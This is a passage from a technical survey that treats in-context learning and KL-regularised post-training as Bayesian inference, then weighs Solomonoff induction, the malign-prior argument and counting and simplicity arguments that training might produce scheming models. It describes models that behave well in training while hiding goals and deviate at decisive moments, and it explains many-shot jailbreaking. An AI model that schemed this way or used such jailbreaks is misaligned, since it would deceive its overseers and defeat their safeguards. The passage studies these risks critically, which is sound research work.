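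where each loss is the KL divergence from the Bayesian forecast. Suppose the correct forecast for heads is 0.6, and a model gives 0.5 for one ordering of the data and 0.7 for another. The averaged forecast is perfect, so all of the excess loss, about 0.031 bits, comes from using a single ordering.

After 256 tosses, the excess loss was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. These gaps are large, because a Bayesian who has seen N tosses is itself only about 0.72/N bits worse than a forecaster who knows the bias. By this rough conversion, the smaller model predicted about as well as a Bayesian who had seen only 32 of the 256 tosses, and the larger one about as well as a Bayesian who had seen 52. Averaging the smaller model's forecasts over different orderings cut its excess loss to about 0.002 bits, which matches a Bayesian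 who had seen roughly 140 tosses. This supports the "in expectation" part of the title, although ordinary use of a model involves a single ordering.

With few examples, the averaged forecasts were much closer to the Bayesian forecasts than to the raw frequencies. They were about as close to the add-one rule's forecasts, using the rule from the coin of unknown bias. That rule is also Bayesian, with a slightly different prior, so the comparison supports Bayesian-like smoothing but doesn't identify the prior.

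Chlon and colleagues traced much of the order sensitivity to the position information that transformers receive with each word. Restarting the position count at every example reduced how much Qwen's forecasts varied with order by a factor of about 21, while the loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. In a task where the first example carried special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. Position information is therefore useful in general, but introduces errors when order is irrelevant. Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers without it, and these were exchangeable to numerical precision. When Chaudhry and Gadkari removed position information from one of their small classifiers, its accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 78.2%.

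Averaging over 16 orderings of the worked examples lowered Qwen's loss on multiple-choice exam questions by only 0.0023. On questions to be answered from several pieces of evidence, averaging over the order of the evidence lowered its loss by a larger amount, 0.10 nats per token (a word or part of a word).

In this reply, Chlon and colleagues drop the claim of exact Bayesian inference and argue only that forecasts are close to Bayesian on average, which is roughly what we expected from the log-loss argument. Their result doesn't address the evidence about drift, because they scored forecasts on supplied data and not on long sequences that the model generated itself. An average is also weak evidence about the worst ordering, which matters to anyone who needs a guarantee for every prompt.

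### Treating examples as evidence

Bayesian models can also predict how behaviour changes as a prompt gets longer. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a formula for the probability of the correct next answer after n examples. With two candidate tasks, it is

p(n) = (ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn)).

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the prior probabilities of the tasks, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that each task gives to the correct answer, and K measures how much evidence an example provides.

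If P₁ = 0.9, P₂ = 0.5 and K = 1, each example multiplies the odds of the first task by 1.8. With a prior of 1%, that task becomes the more probable one after eight examples. With a prior of 0.01%, it takes 16, so making a behaviour a hundred times less likely beforehand only doubles the number of examples needed. This is one explanation for many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a prompt with examples of a forbidden behaviour until the model continues the pattern.

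Arora and colleagues tested the Bayesian formula on small transformers trained on artificial text drawn equally from five sources. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should be. When they fitted the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had an average relative error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the best alternative. When they fitted the whole curve, a logistic formula did slightly better. The better extrapolation is moderate evidence for the Bayesian account, but several formulas can produce curves of this shape.

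Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, study activation steering as well as in-context examples. Steering changes a model's internal activity by adding a vector that represents some trait. In their account, examples act as evidence and steering changes the prior, so the two effects add in the log odds of the trait.

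In one experiment, researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of answers matching a persona, such as a narcissistic one, while varying the strength of steering. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 over five personas. This is strong evidence that the effects of the examples and the steering add in log odds. It doesn't show that steering changes a prior, since a fixed amount of extra evidence would add to the log odds in the same way.

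To fit the data, the model also had to depart from exact Bayesian updating. N independent examples should provide N times as much evidence as one, but in the fitted model the evidence grows as N^(1−α), as it did for training steps in Wurgaft and colleagues' earlier formula. This discounting would also make uncertainty shrink too slowly, as Falck and colleagues observed in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but nobody has shown that the two findings have the same cause.

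### Training models to update consistently

Developers could train a model to behave more like a Bayesian. Falck and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-3 model on 10,000 sequences of tosses from coins with random biases. The fine-tuned model followed the martingale property more closely but still failed some of their checks.

Kim and colleagues trained their models to make early forecasts match the ones they would settle on after several more answers. This greatly reduced drift in both models on all three sets of questions. But the training target is the model's own later forecast, which may be wrong, and less drift didn't always bring better-calibrated probabilities. This is to be expected, since a forecaster who never learns also has the martingale property.

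### Post-training as conditioning

A language model usually goes through post-training, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For each prompt, it seeks a distribution over responses, π, that maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the model before this training and β sets the strength of the penalty. If r(y) is the reward for response y, define

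π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π equals π*. The optimum therefore has the form of a posterior, with the original model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood.

The optimum of KL-regularised fine-tuning fits the Bayesian account of jailbreaking, in which examples in the prompt can overcome a low prior. If the KL penalty has weight β = 0.1 and a forbidden behaviour has a reward 1 lower than the alternative, the optimum divides the behaviour's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If each example multiplies the odds by 1.8, about 17 more examples offset this reduction. Arora and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful behaviour a lower prior than the base version did, but learned it from examples just as easily.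 In their small transformers, light fine-tuning mainly changed the prior, while heavier fine-tuning also changed how the network modelled each source.

A posterior in this sense needn't give Bayesian forecasts. Suppose that, given the evidence in a prompt, answer A is correct with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the original model answers in those proportions. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.05, the optimal model multiplies the odds of A by e⁴, so it answers A 98.8% of the time. It is correct more often than the original model, but its probabilities no longer reflect the evidence. The same sharpening could make a model generate numbers with too little variance, as GPT-3.5 did. Falck and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models in their study, generally did worst. They suspected that instruction tuning was the cause, but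 these two models also differed from the rest in other ways.

Real training may not reach the optimum either. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a billion under the original model, and its reward is 20β higher than that of every other response. The optimal model would produce it about a third of the time. But a training run that samples a million responses to this prompt has only about a 0.1% chance of producing it, unless training on other responses happens to make it more likely. If it is never sampled, its reward can't be used to make it more common. Training also adjusts weights that all prompts share, so an improvement on one prompt can move the model away from the optimum on another, and developers stop training after a limited number of steps. The formula describes only the optimum of the objective, so how close a particular model comes to it has to be measured.

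## Solomonoff induction as an idealization of trained predictors

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the data. No computer can run it exactly, but some writers still use it as a model of what large-scale training moves toward, and draw conclusions from it about how powerful predictors might fail.

### The prior and its error bound

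A universal machine is a computer that can run any program. Suppose it reads its program one bit at a time, and each bit comes from a fair coin toss. A particular program p with a length of ℓ(p) bits then has probability 2^(−ℓ(p)). The Solomonoff prior of a string x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

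After the data x, the predicted probability that the next symbol is a is M(xa)/M(x). This is a posterior predictive, because the data eliminate every program that printed something else and leave the relative weights of the others unchanged. A remaining 20-bit program, for example, still has 1,024 times the weight of a remaining 30-bit one. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can sum to less than 1. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues therefore use a version rescaled to sum to 1 in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024).

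Suppose a source generates strings with probabilities μ(x), and the shortest program for these probabilities has K(μ) bits. The Solomonoff prior gives this source a weight of at least 2^(−K(μ)), ignoring a constant that depends on the machine. It follows that M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x), and taking logarithms gives

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + K(μ) · ln 2.

The total log loss is therefore at most K(μ) · ln 2 nats higher than that of a forecaster who knows the source. For a 1,000-bit source, the excess is at most 693 nats, no matter how many symbols the data contain. Grau-Moya and colleagues state the same limit for squared Hellinger distance, a measure of error that never exceeds the KL divergence.

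The bound requires only that some program can describe the source. The examples need not be independent or come from a fixed distribution. But M is uncomputable, because no general method can tell which programs will eventually print another symbol. A computable version limits the length and running time of the programs. Its total loss exceeds that of any program within those limits by at most about that program's length.

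### Where the errors can fall

The bound limits the total excess loss but not when it occurs. A bound of 1,000 bits allows 50 forecasts that each give the true outcome a probability of one in a million, since each adds about 20 bits. Over a billion forecasts, the average excess loss would be only 0.000001 bits, even if those 50 forecasts were the ones that mattered most.

Suppose two programs of equal length agree on the first million symbols and then disagree. They still have equal weight at that point, so if all other programs have negligible weight, Solomonoff induction splits its next forecast evenly between them. Whichever program is wrong loses all its weight once the next symbol is observed, but someone may already have acted on the forecast.

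In the comments on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), one commenter suggested that the error bound gives a reason to trust a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction. Another replied that a program with its own goals could predict well almost all the time, stay far below the bound, and save its errors for moments when they are useful. The program could also make false forecasts about actions that nobody is likely to take, which would never count as errors because nobody would observe the outcome.

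### The malign-prior argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that the Solomonoff prior is "malign", meaning that anyone who relied on it for important decisions would be open to manipulation. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives a fuller exposition. The argument has three premises:

1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent beings evolve.
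2. Some of these beings would gain by making their universe's output match our data, then deviating at an important moment.
3. Programs of this kind could outweigh the programs that describe our data directly.

Xu illustrates the idea with the task of predicting what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person and their surroundings, or simulate our whole universe and pick out the typing. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Solomonoff's prior weights programs only by length, so it doesn't penalize the enormous running time this would take.

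### Reasoners in short programs

Xu supports the premise about short programs with Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid turn on and off according to a simple rule. In the most compact language he considers, the rule takes 6 bytes. He guesses that 8 bytes could specify a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and that 2 more could specify which cell to read and how often. That makes 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. By comparison, he estimates that anyone making an important decision with the Solomonoff prior would have data containing at least a megabyte of information.

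The weak point of this estimate is the starting pattern, since nobody has shown that an 8 × 8 block of cells can lead to intelligent life. Wyeth adds that the beings must evolve fairly quickly, because a program may need many extra bits to point to a late moment in its universe's history. Xu notes that short programs can specify some enormous numbers. But most enormous numbers have no short description, so this helps only if a suitable time has one.

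### Reasons to predict well and then deviate

According to Xu, beings who discover that their universe has simple laws could infer that their actions affect Solomonoff forecasts made elsewhere. They could simulate someone who uses these forecasts and reproduce that person's data in the part of their universe that is printed by the program computing it. They could then change the output just before the person makes a decision, to influence, for example, which program the person runs next.

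One objection is that a program that predicts accurately and then deviates must be longer than one that only predicts accurately. Xu replies that the program contains only the laws and starting conditions of the simulated universe. The inhabitants work out the strategy themselves, so it doesn't add to the program's length.

The beings face a harder problem because they can't observe which part of their universe the program prints. Two programs that read different cells can contain exactly the same inhabitants with exactly the same evidence. Xu answers that the beings could send their message through many simple channels at once. This would work for only some of the programs that contain them, which lowers the total weight they control.

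The beings may also have little reason to try. Simulating other universes would take resources they could use for something else, and groups with opposite aims might cancel out each other's influence. Xu thinks the effort could be worthwhile if it gave them influence over many universes, and that one simple universe could dominate any particular decision. Wyeth suspects that caring about influence over all mathematically possible universes is a philosophical mistake. If so, fewer civilizations might try to gain it.

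The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more basic objection in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. Beings inside a computable universe can't simulate anyone who uses the true Solomonoff prior, because that prior is uncomputable. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but a practical predictor would favour fast programs and so give little weight to one that has to simulate a whole universe before it makes a useful forecast.

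Self-reference is also a problem. If the approximation runs the beings' own program, their simulation of the approximation's user contains a simulation of themselves. Each simulation runs more slowly than the world containing it, so the output they wanted to change could already be in their past.

A commenter replied that influence doesn't require a complete simulation, just as an expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will choose whom to trust without simulating it. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that such influence is impossible. But as nostalgebraist points out, the argument then depends on how well the beings can approximate a system that contains them, and small errors could change the outcome completely.

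### The contest with direct descriptions

A direct description of our data has to specify the laws of physics, the starting conditions of our universe and the location of the sensor that collects the data. The location may take many bits to specify, because it has to distinguish one camera on one planet from everything else in the universe. The indirect description has to specify the other universe, its output channel and some way to select our data from all the data that its inhabitants could imitate.

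Xu argues that an "anthropic update" gives the inhabitants an advantage in this selection. They can ignore every universe where nobody uses a version of the Solomonoff prior that favours them. He guesses that this leaves one universe in a million to one in a billion, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to target. Together, these restrictions would shorten the indirect description by 30 to 40 bits.

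Wyeth was sceptical at first, because the other civilization also has to specify our planet. He changed his mind in part because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that its data come from a sensor attached to a predictor. Its prior gives equal weight to data from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. A civilization that only wants to influence decision-makers can ignore such places, so it needs less information to specify our location.

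However, a program could apply the same restriction without simulating a civilization, by considering only data that decision-makers would feed to the prior. If that program is shorter, it gains the same advantage and contains no agents with a reason to deviate. Christiano's supporters have to argue that a program specifying simple laws that give rise to intelligent life can be shorter than one that specifies the restriction directly.

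Small differences in program length would decide which program dominates the forecast. If no other programs matter, the shortest manipulative program gets 99.9% of the weight when it is 10 bits shorter than the shortest direct one, and 0.1% when it is 10 bits longer. Nobody can write down either program, and Xu's range for the simulated universe alone spans almost 8,000 bits. The argument therefore shows that manipulation is possible in principle, but not that it is likely. Wyeth similarly finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

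### The extra premise for neural networks

Xu notes that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to neural networks. This also assumes that training selects networks roughly as a prior favouring short programs would, and that networks containing a reasoner are among those it favours. The reasoner would then be a goal-directed computation in the network's weights rather than a civilization in another universe. It might predict well during training because doing so served some other goal.

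Changing the setting also weakens the original premise about short programs. In the Game of Life example, 128 bits are enough because intelligence evolves over an immense number of steps. A network that computes each output in a few hundred layers can't run that many steps, so its weights would have to encode the reasoner directly. Wyeth makes the related point that in Solomonoff induction, if a program has to spell out the intelligence, pointing directly to the data would be simpler.

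A penalty on running time has a similar effect. The speed prior, which Xu discusses as a possible remedy, subtracts the logarithm of a program's running time from its log weight. A universe that takes 10³⁰ steps to produce a useful forecast would lose about 100 bits, nearly as many as Xu's estimate for its whole description. Xu cautions that the penalty wouldn't exclude fast reasoners. He also attributes to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger the argument that a fast program can still contain slower parts that pursue other goals.

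### Deep learning as cheap Solomonoff induction

The main theoretical reason to accept the extra premise is that simple functions may occupy more of weight space, just as short programs occupy more of program space. Suppose every program has 100 bits and all are equally likely. If a task needs only 20 bits, the other 80 can take any value, so 2⁸⁰ programs perform it. Only 2⁵⁰ programs perform a task that needs 50 bits. A random program is therefore about a billion times as likely to perform the simpler task, even though the prior doesn't explicitly favor simplicity.

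When a function constrains only a few of a network's weights, the others can vary without changing it. The learning coefficient measures this kind of degeneracy, which is consistent with the bias towards compressible functions that Valle Pérez and colleagues found in random networks. On this view, fitting a large network to data is a low-compute approximation of Solomonoff induction.

A bound like Solomonoff's also holds for Bayesian learning with networks. Pick a reference setting of the weights, w*, and a tolerance of ε bits. Let V be the prior probability of drawing weights whose log loss on every possible example is within ε of that of w*. The Bayesian predictor's probability for n labels is at least the contribution from these weights, so

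total loss of the Bayesian ≤ total loss of w* + nε + log₂(1/V).

The term log₂(1/V) replaces program length. If this term is 10,000 bits and ε is 0.001 bits, the excess over a million predictions is at most 11,000 bits, or 0.011 bits per prediction. Unlike the λ/n theorem for singular models, this bound doesn't assume that new inputs come from the training distribution, but it does assume that the predictor learns the correct label after each prediction and updates on it. A network whose weights stay fixed after training can repeat the same error indefinitely on a new kind of input.

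The bound on total excess can be large for a real network. Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimate for Pythia 31M corresponds to 1.2 billion bits, so the bound guarantees an average excess below 0.01 bits per prediction only after more than 120 billion predictions. This is a rough illustration, because they measured average similarity instead of similarity on every input, and their volume estimate is uncertain.

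The bound would resemble Solomonoff's more closely if every short program corresponded to a large volume of weights. This would require a network to simulate a time-limited universal machine using a fixed number of extra bits, whatever program the machine ran. This correspondence is still a conjecture for standard architectures, and it can't be true of every model with adjustable parameters. Polynomials also satisfy the bound, but there is little reason to think that random polynomials are more likely to compute functions with short programs. Recurrent networks, and transformers that write out intermediate steps, can simulate such a machine in principle. The difficulty is showing that the simulation still works when the weights it doesn't need vary freely.

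A proof of the conjecture would apply to Bayesian learning, but it would not show whether SGD finds functions in proportion to their posterior probability. Peleg and Hein's experiments are evidence against this.

### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of randomly generated programs. A network with enough capacity and data should then predict like a Bayesian whose prior is the distribution over programs, by the log-loss argument. They prove that, under mild conditions, any computable distribution that gives every program some probability yields a universal prior. This allowed them to replace fair coin tosses with a distribution that produced interesting programs 137 times as often.

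Their programming language had seven instructions and 17 output symbols. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols. They trained five kinds of network, including LSTMs and transformers, in three sizes.

The larger networks generally predicted better. Solomonoff induction's forecasts weren't available, so the researchers calculated the loss of a predictor that gives each output the prior probability of the program that generated it, after removing redundant instructions. All the networks did better than this predictor, which is encouraging because they never saw the programs. But the predictor counts only one program for each output, while the Solomonoff prior sums over all the programs that produce it, so the comparison doesn't show how close the networks came to Solomonoff induction.

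A separate experiment used networks trained on a binary source for which an exact Bayesian predictor exists. The number of previous symbols that affected the next one varied. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched the exact predictor on sequences of the training length. On sequences four times as long, the LSTMs still did well but the transformers failed. Solomonoff induction would have no such limit on length.

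Networks trained on program outputs also did somewhat better than chance on other tasks. Transformers improved most on a set of 15 algorithmic problems, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, though the gain in accuracy was small. This suggests that random programs contain some reusable patterns.

The training data also limit how universal these predictors can be. Each network was trained on up to 64 million sequences (500,000 batches of 128). If all seven instructions were equally likely, a particular program with ten instructions would have about a 20% chance of appearing at all. The networks therefore have to learn about longer programs by generalizing from shorter ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction.

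These experiments support the in-context claim for a prior the researchers chose. They provide little evidence for the cheap-induction argument, which concerns the prior implicit in the network's weights.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Solomonoff induction compares programs of every length and lets each run as long as it needs, whereas training adjusts the weights of a circuit with a fixed size and a fixed number of steps per output. The fixed size isn't a serious problem, because the padding argument applies to programs that all have the same length. The limit on running time matters more, because a function with a short program may need a very large circuit if that program takes a long time to run.

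Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that a network might need as many layers as the program has steps, but that transformers can sometimes use shortcuts. In their example, a transformer reproduces T steps of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of T. Writing out intermediate reasoning also gives a model more steps. Neither method makes it feasible to simulate the evolution of a civilization, so the fixed-circuit objection is strong against the original malign-prior scenario, but it is weaker against a reasoner that fits directly into the weights.

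SGD is also a local search, so it may never reach a short program. Suppose each input has 100 bits, and its correct label is whether a hidden set of 50 positions contains an odd number of ones. A short program can compute this label, since specifying the hidden set takes at most 100 bits. A Bayesian who considers every possible set eliminates about half of the wrong ones with each random example. After 110 examples, the chance that any wrong set remains is below one in a thousand, and ordinary linear algebra can find the right one quickly.

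Gradient descent has far more trouble with this task. A guess that is wrong about just one position gives the correct label on exactly half of all inputs, the same as a random guess. The loss therefore gives almost no indication that a guess is close. This failure is specific to functions that have no useful partial solutions, and many practical tasks do have them. But it shows that a function can be easy to learn under a program-length prior and still be practically unreachable for SGD.

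Another difficulty is that Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of universal machine. By the invariance theorem, the length of the shortest version of a program differs by at most a constant between two universal machines, because one can run an interpreter for the other, but the constant can be large. Xu cites Game of Life programs of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages. The shortest and longest differ by 720 bits, which changes the program's weight by a factor of about 10²¹⁷. Enough data can overcome any fixed constant, but when two programs both fit all the data so far, the constant can still determine which gets more weight. So even if a network architecture did act like a universal machine, its prior could favour very different solutions from a Solomonoff prior defined on a conventional machine.

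A network's preference for simplicity may not be a preference for short programs. A short program can print the first million binary digits of π, but the digits pass most statistical tests for randomness, and ordinary compression software can't detect their pattern. Conversely, a smooth curve with many arbitrary coefficients needs a long description but may be easy for a network to fit. The evidence from Valle Pérez and colleagues is based on how well outputs compress, which is a poor guide to program length in cases like π.

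Together, these objections make the extra premise doubtful as a literal claim about SGD. There is good evidence for a general bias towards simple functions, but that is far from enough for the malign-prior argument, which depends on the relative weights of particular solutions that fit the same data.

### Training and in-context prediction

Writers apply the Solomonoff idealization both to training and to the forecasts of a trained network with fixed weights. The first use needs evidence that training finds functions in proportion to a program-length prior, and the second needs evidence that the network's forecasts match a mixture over programs.

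Christiano's worry that training could produce a network with its own goals uses this idealization of training. Some counting arguments for scheming, which estimate how likely training is to produce a system that only pretends to share its developers' goals, also reason about a prior over training outcomes. Grau-Moya and colleagues' results give these arguments almost no support, because many different training processes could produce the same in-context forecasts.

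The in-context idealization matters for proposals to use a powerful predictor as an adviser. Even a predictor with no goals might assign some probability to the hypothesis that someone is manipulating its data. Some guarantees for systems that imitate a human also rely on averaging over many hypotheses, but an explicitly Bayesian predictor could do this averaging without any assumption about SGD.

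For language models, the in-context prior comes mainly from human writing. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the models' ability to learn from examples could be a sign of rough Solomonoff induction, but they don't test this. They also note that universal machines don't necessarily assign high probability to the tasks people care about. Conversely, training on human text gives no obvious reason to expect a model to assign a weight of 2^(−128) to a particular Game of Life universe, which matters for the malign-prior argument.

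Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that the worry doesn't depend much on Solomonoff induction. In his version, an advanced predictor reasons that simulations of its situation are easy to create, so it is probably in one. It then changes its forecasts because it expects the simulators to intervene after an important decision. The argument requires the predictor to accept this reasoning, but it doesn't require the predictor's training or in-context forecasts to follow a program-length prior.

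## Arguments about which behaviour training selects

Christiano's worry that training could produce a network with its own goals is one of several predictions about which network SGD will find among the many that fit the data. Some writers make such predictions by counting or weighing the possible networks, which is the right method if training samples from a posterior. Others think the outcome depends on the order in which a network acquires its abilities and goals, in which case weighing the finished networks isn't enough.

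### Counting arguments for scheming

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses "scheming" to mean behaving well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. A scheming model has to understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the training episode ends, and expect that getting high reward now will give it or other AIs power later. The alternatives he considers are models that pursue the goal their developers specified, models that want the reward itself, and models that pursue some other goal without trying to game the training process.

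His strict counting argument has the following steps, with the unstated fourth one written out:

1. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, because behaving well serves that goal.
3. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers among high-reward models.
4. Other things being equal, SGD selects each kind of model in proportion to how many there are.
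5. So we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

The hazy counting argument claims less:

1. If scheming is a good strategy for long-term goals, a model could become a schemer in many ways and still earn high reward.
2. We have no convincing account of why training would avoid all of them.
3. So scheming deserves substantial probability.

Carlsmith finds the hazy version more persuasive, though he admits it isn't especially principled. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed models capable of it, and calls this a gut estimate.

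Both versions assume that scheming would work, which requires a schemer's goals to survive training and later gain enough influence to make the effort worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks neither is obvious. Training keeps adjusting a model even after it starts scheming, and those adjustments could change its goals.

Hubinger's argument is about simplicity. As Carlsmith presents it, the steps are roughly these:

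1. SGD favours models whose algorithm would be short if a programmer rewrote it as code.
2. The competing models share the same knowledge of the world and the same planning procedure, so their programs differ in length only in the part that states the goal.
3. Almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so the simplest such goal is probably shorter than the goal of any non-schemer with high reward.
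4. So SGD favours schemers.

Carlsmith doubts the second premise. A schemer has to work out when to behave and when to defect, which could require parameters that other models don't need.

### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that SGD should nearly always produce a network that overfits. Such a network fits the training data but fails on new data. Overfitting networks are more numerous because they can do almost anything on new data, while a network that does well there has to compute a fairly specific function.

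Their example is a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions answer all 992 correctly. A function chosen uniformly at random from these would get about one unseen problem in 20,000 right, whereas real networks learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. In an experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, researchers deliberately trained classifiers to do badly on held-out data. These classifiers fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%, while ordinary SGD reached 98.5%. The experiment shows that bad solutions exist, but because the researchers trained for them, it doesn't show that an unlucky random start would lead to one.

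Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should assign possibilities equal probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint. Counting goals, functions or weight settings likewise gives different answers, and we need to know the selection process to decide which count to use.

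The overfitting example shows that step 4 of the strict argument does not hold in general. It is weaker evidence that training avoids schemers, because held-out tests detect overfitting, but a schemer would pass them.

Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting an argument for scheming doesn't justify a number that low, so they also need evidence that training disfavours schemers. They briefly point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape. They also deny that a network has a separate "slot" for its goal. If a model is a collection of habits that different situations trigger, its goals are just a summary of its behaviour, so there is no list of goals to count.

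### Counting weights or programs instead

Hubinger replied that the overfitting example counts functions when it should count programs or weight settings. Simple functions correspond to more of both, so counting either one leads to the correct prediction that networks generalize. He agreed that counting functions fails, and added that researchers don't understand weight space well enough to count weight settings effectively.

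This reply answers the overfitting example, but it changes steps 3 and 4. If we count weight settings, step 4 now requires SGD to find each function with probability proportional to the volume of weights that compute it, which is the function-posterior claim. If we count programs, it requires training to follow something like Solomonoff's prior, which is the Solomonoff claim applied to training. Step 3 now requires schemers to have more total volume or program weight than non-schemers, and a long list of possible goals doesn't establish that.

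A reviewer in the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* asks what counting contributes once policies are weighted by simplicity. His example is the video-game agent that learned to move right instead of collecting the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem. An enormous number of strange policies also fit those episodes, so an unweighted count would have predicted one of them.

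Another participant replies that such agents are far too limited to scheme. They argue that for a model that can scheme, every goal is compatible with the training data, because the best way to pursue any goal is to give the right answers until training ends. This argument is a fair reason not to rely much on the video game. But it depends on the model already having the ability and motivation to scheme, so it can't be evidence that training will produce them.

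Carlsmith tried to estimate how many parameters a model could save by having a schemer's simpler goal instead of honesty. If a trillion-parameter model uses 1% of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each takes about a million parameters. But a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it, so it can save only on the parameters that mark which concept is its goal. With 2⁵⁰ concepts, a label for each needs no more than 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most one twenty-billionth of the model, which he considers a very small advantage.

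How much 50 bits matter depends on why SGD prefers simple goals. If simpler goals help by freeing parameters for other uses, saving 50 bits makes a negligible difference. But if training follows a program-length prior, saving 50 bits changes the odds by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

Suppose every label has 50 bits, half of the concepts would motivate scheming, and only one is the intended goal. Schemers together then have 2⁴⁹ times the weight of the intended model. If scheming also takes 30 extra bits of reasoning, their lead falls to 2¹⁹, or about 500,000 to 1. If it takes 70 extra bits, the intended model leads by about two million to one. Nobody can estimate the length of that reasoning to within 40 bits, so the simplicity argument can't establish which kind of model would win. The malign-prior argument has the same weakness.

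### A million to one

Suppose researchers managed to measure the volumes and found that, among the networks that fit the training data, benign ones occupy a million times as much volume as harmful ones. A posterior sampler would then produce a harmful network about once in a million runs.

Mingard and colleagues found that SGD's probabilities for common functions were typically within a factor of ten of the posterior's. Their evidence doesn't justify applying the same factor to harmful networks, which would put the risk between one in 100,000 and one in ten million. If SGD reached harmful networks 10,000 times as often as the posterior implies, they would appear in about 1% of runs. The benign functions would lose only about 1% of their probability, so a comparison of common functions would still show almost perfect agreement. SGD might also never reach the harmful networks.

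Their experiment also compared networks only on ordinary test images. A schemer would agree with a benign network on ordinary tests, so a similar experiment would count the two together. The combined frequency could match the posterior perfectly even if SGD produced schemers and benign networks in completely different proportions from the posterior's.

The volume ratio bounds the risk only if we can also limit how much more often SGD finds the harmful networks than posterior sampling would. If SGD finds them at most 100 times as often, the risk is at most about one in 10,000.

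The hazy argument doesn't depend on the function-posterior or Solomonoff claim, because it rests on our ignorance of what training selects. It gives us a reason not to dismiss scheming, but little reason to put the probability of scheming at 25% rather than 1%.

### Path dependence

In 2022, Hubinger distinguished between low and high path dependence in training. If path dependence is low, similar training processes reach essentially the same kind of solution whatever happens early on, so we can predict the result by comparing finished models. If it is high, training runs can produce very different models depending on what each one learns first, so we have to follow the sequence of training steps to predict the result.

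Carlsmith describes three routes to scheming, which differ in this sequence:

- The model acquires a long-term goal first, then learns enough about its situation to start scheming.
- The model understands its situation first and later acquires a long-term goal for unrelated reasons.
- The model understands its situation, and SGD gives it a long-term goal because scheming would raise its reward.

One objection to the last route is that it has to consist of tiny changes to the weights that each improve the reward. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously but doesn't think it rules the route out, since people have made similar, mistaken arguments that eyes couldn't evolve. He also notes that a model that starts scheming early could lock in its goals, even if SGD would otherwise favour a different model.

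If path dependence is low and SGD strongly favours simple goals, training may produce goals that seem bizarre. Carlsmith imagines that "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest possible long-term goal. A model trained to collect gold coins might then end up with that goal, although hydrogen played no part in its training. He is sceptical of such predictions, partly because he doubts that we can ignore the path SGD takes.

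Under exact posterior sampling, the order of the training data makes no difference. For two batches of data, D₁ and D₂, the posterior is

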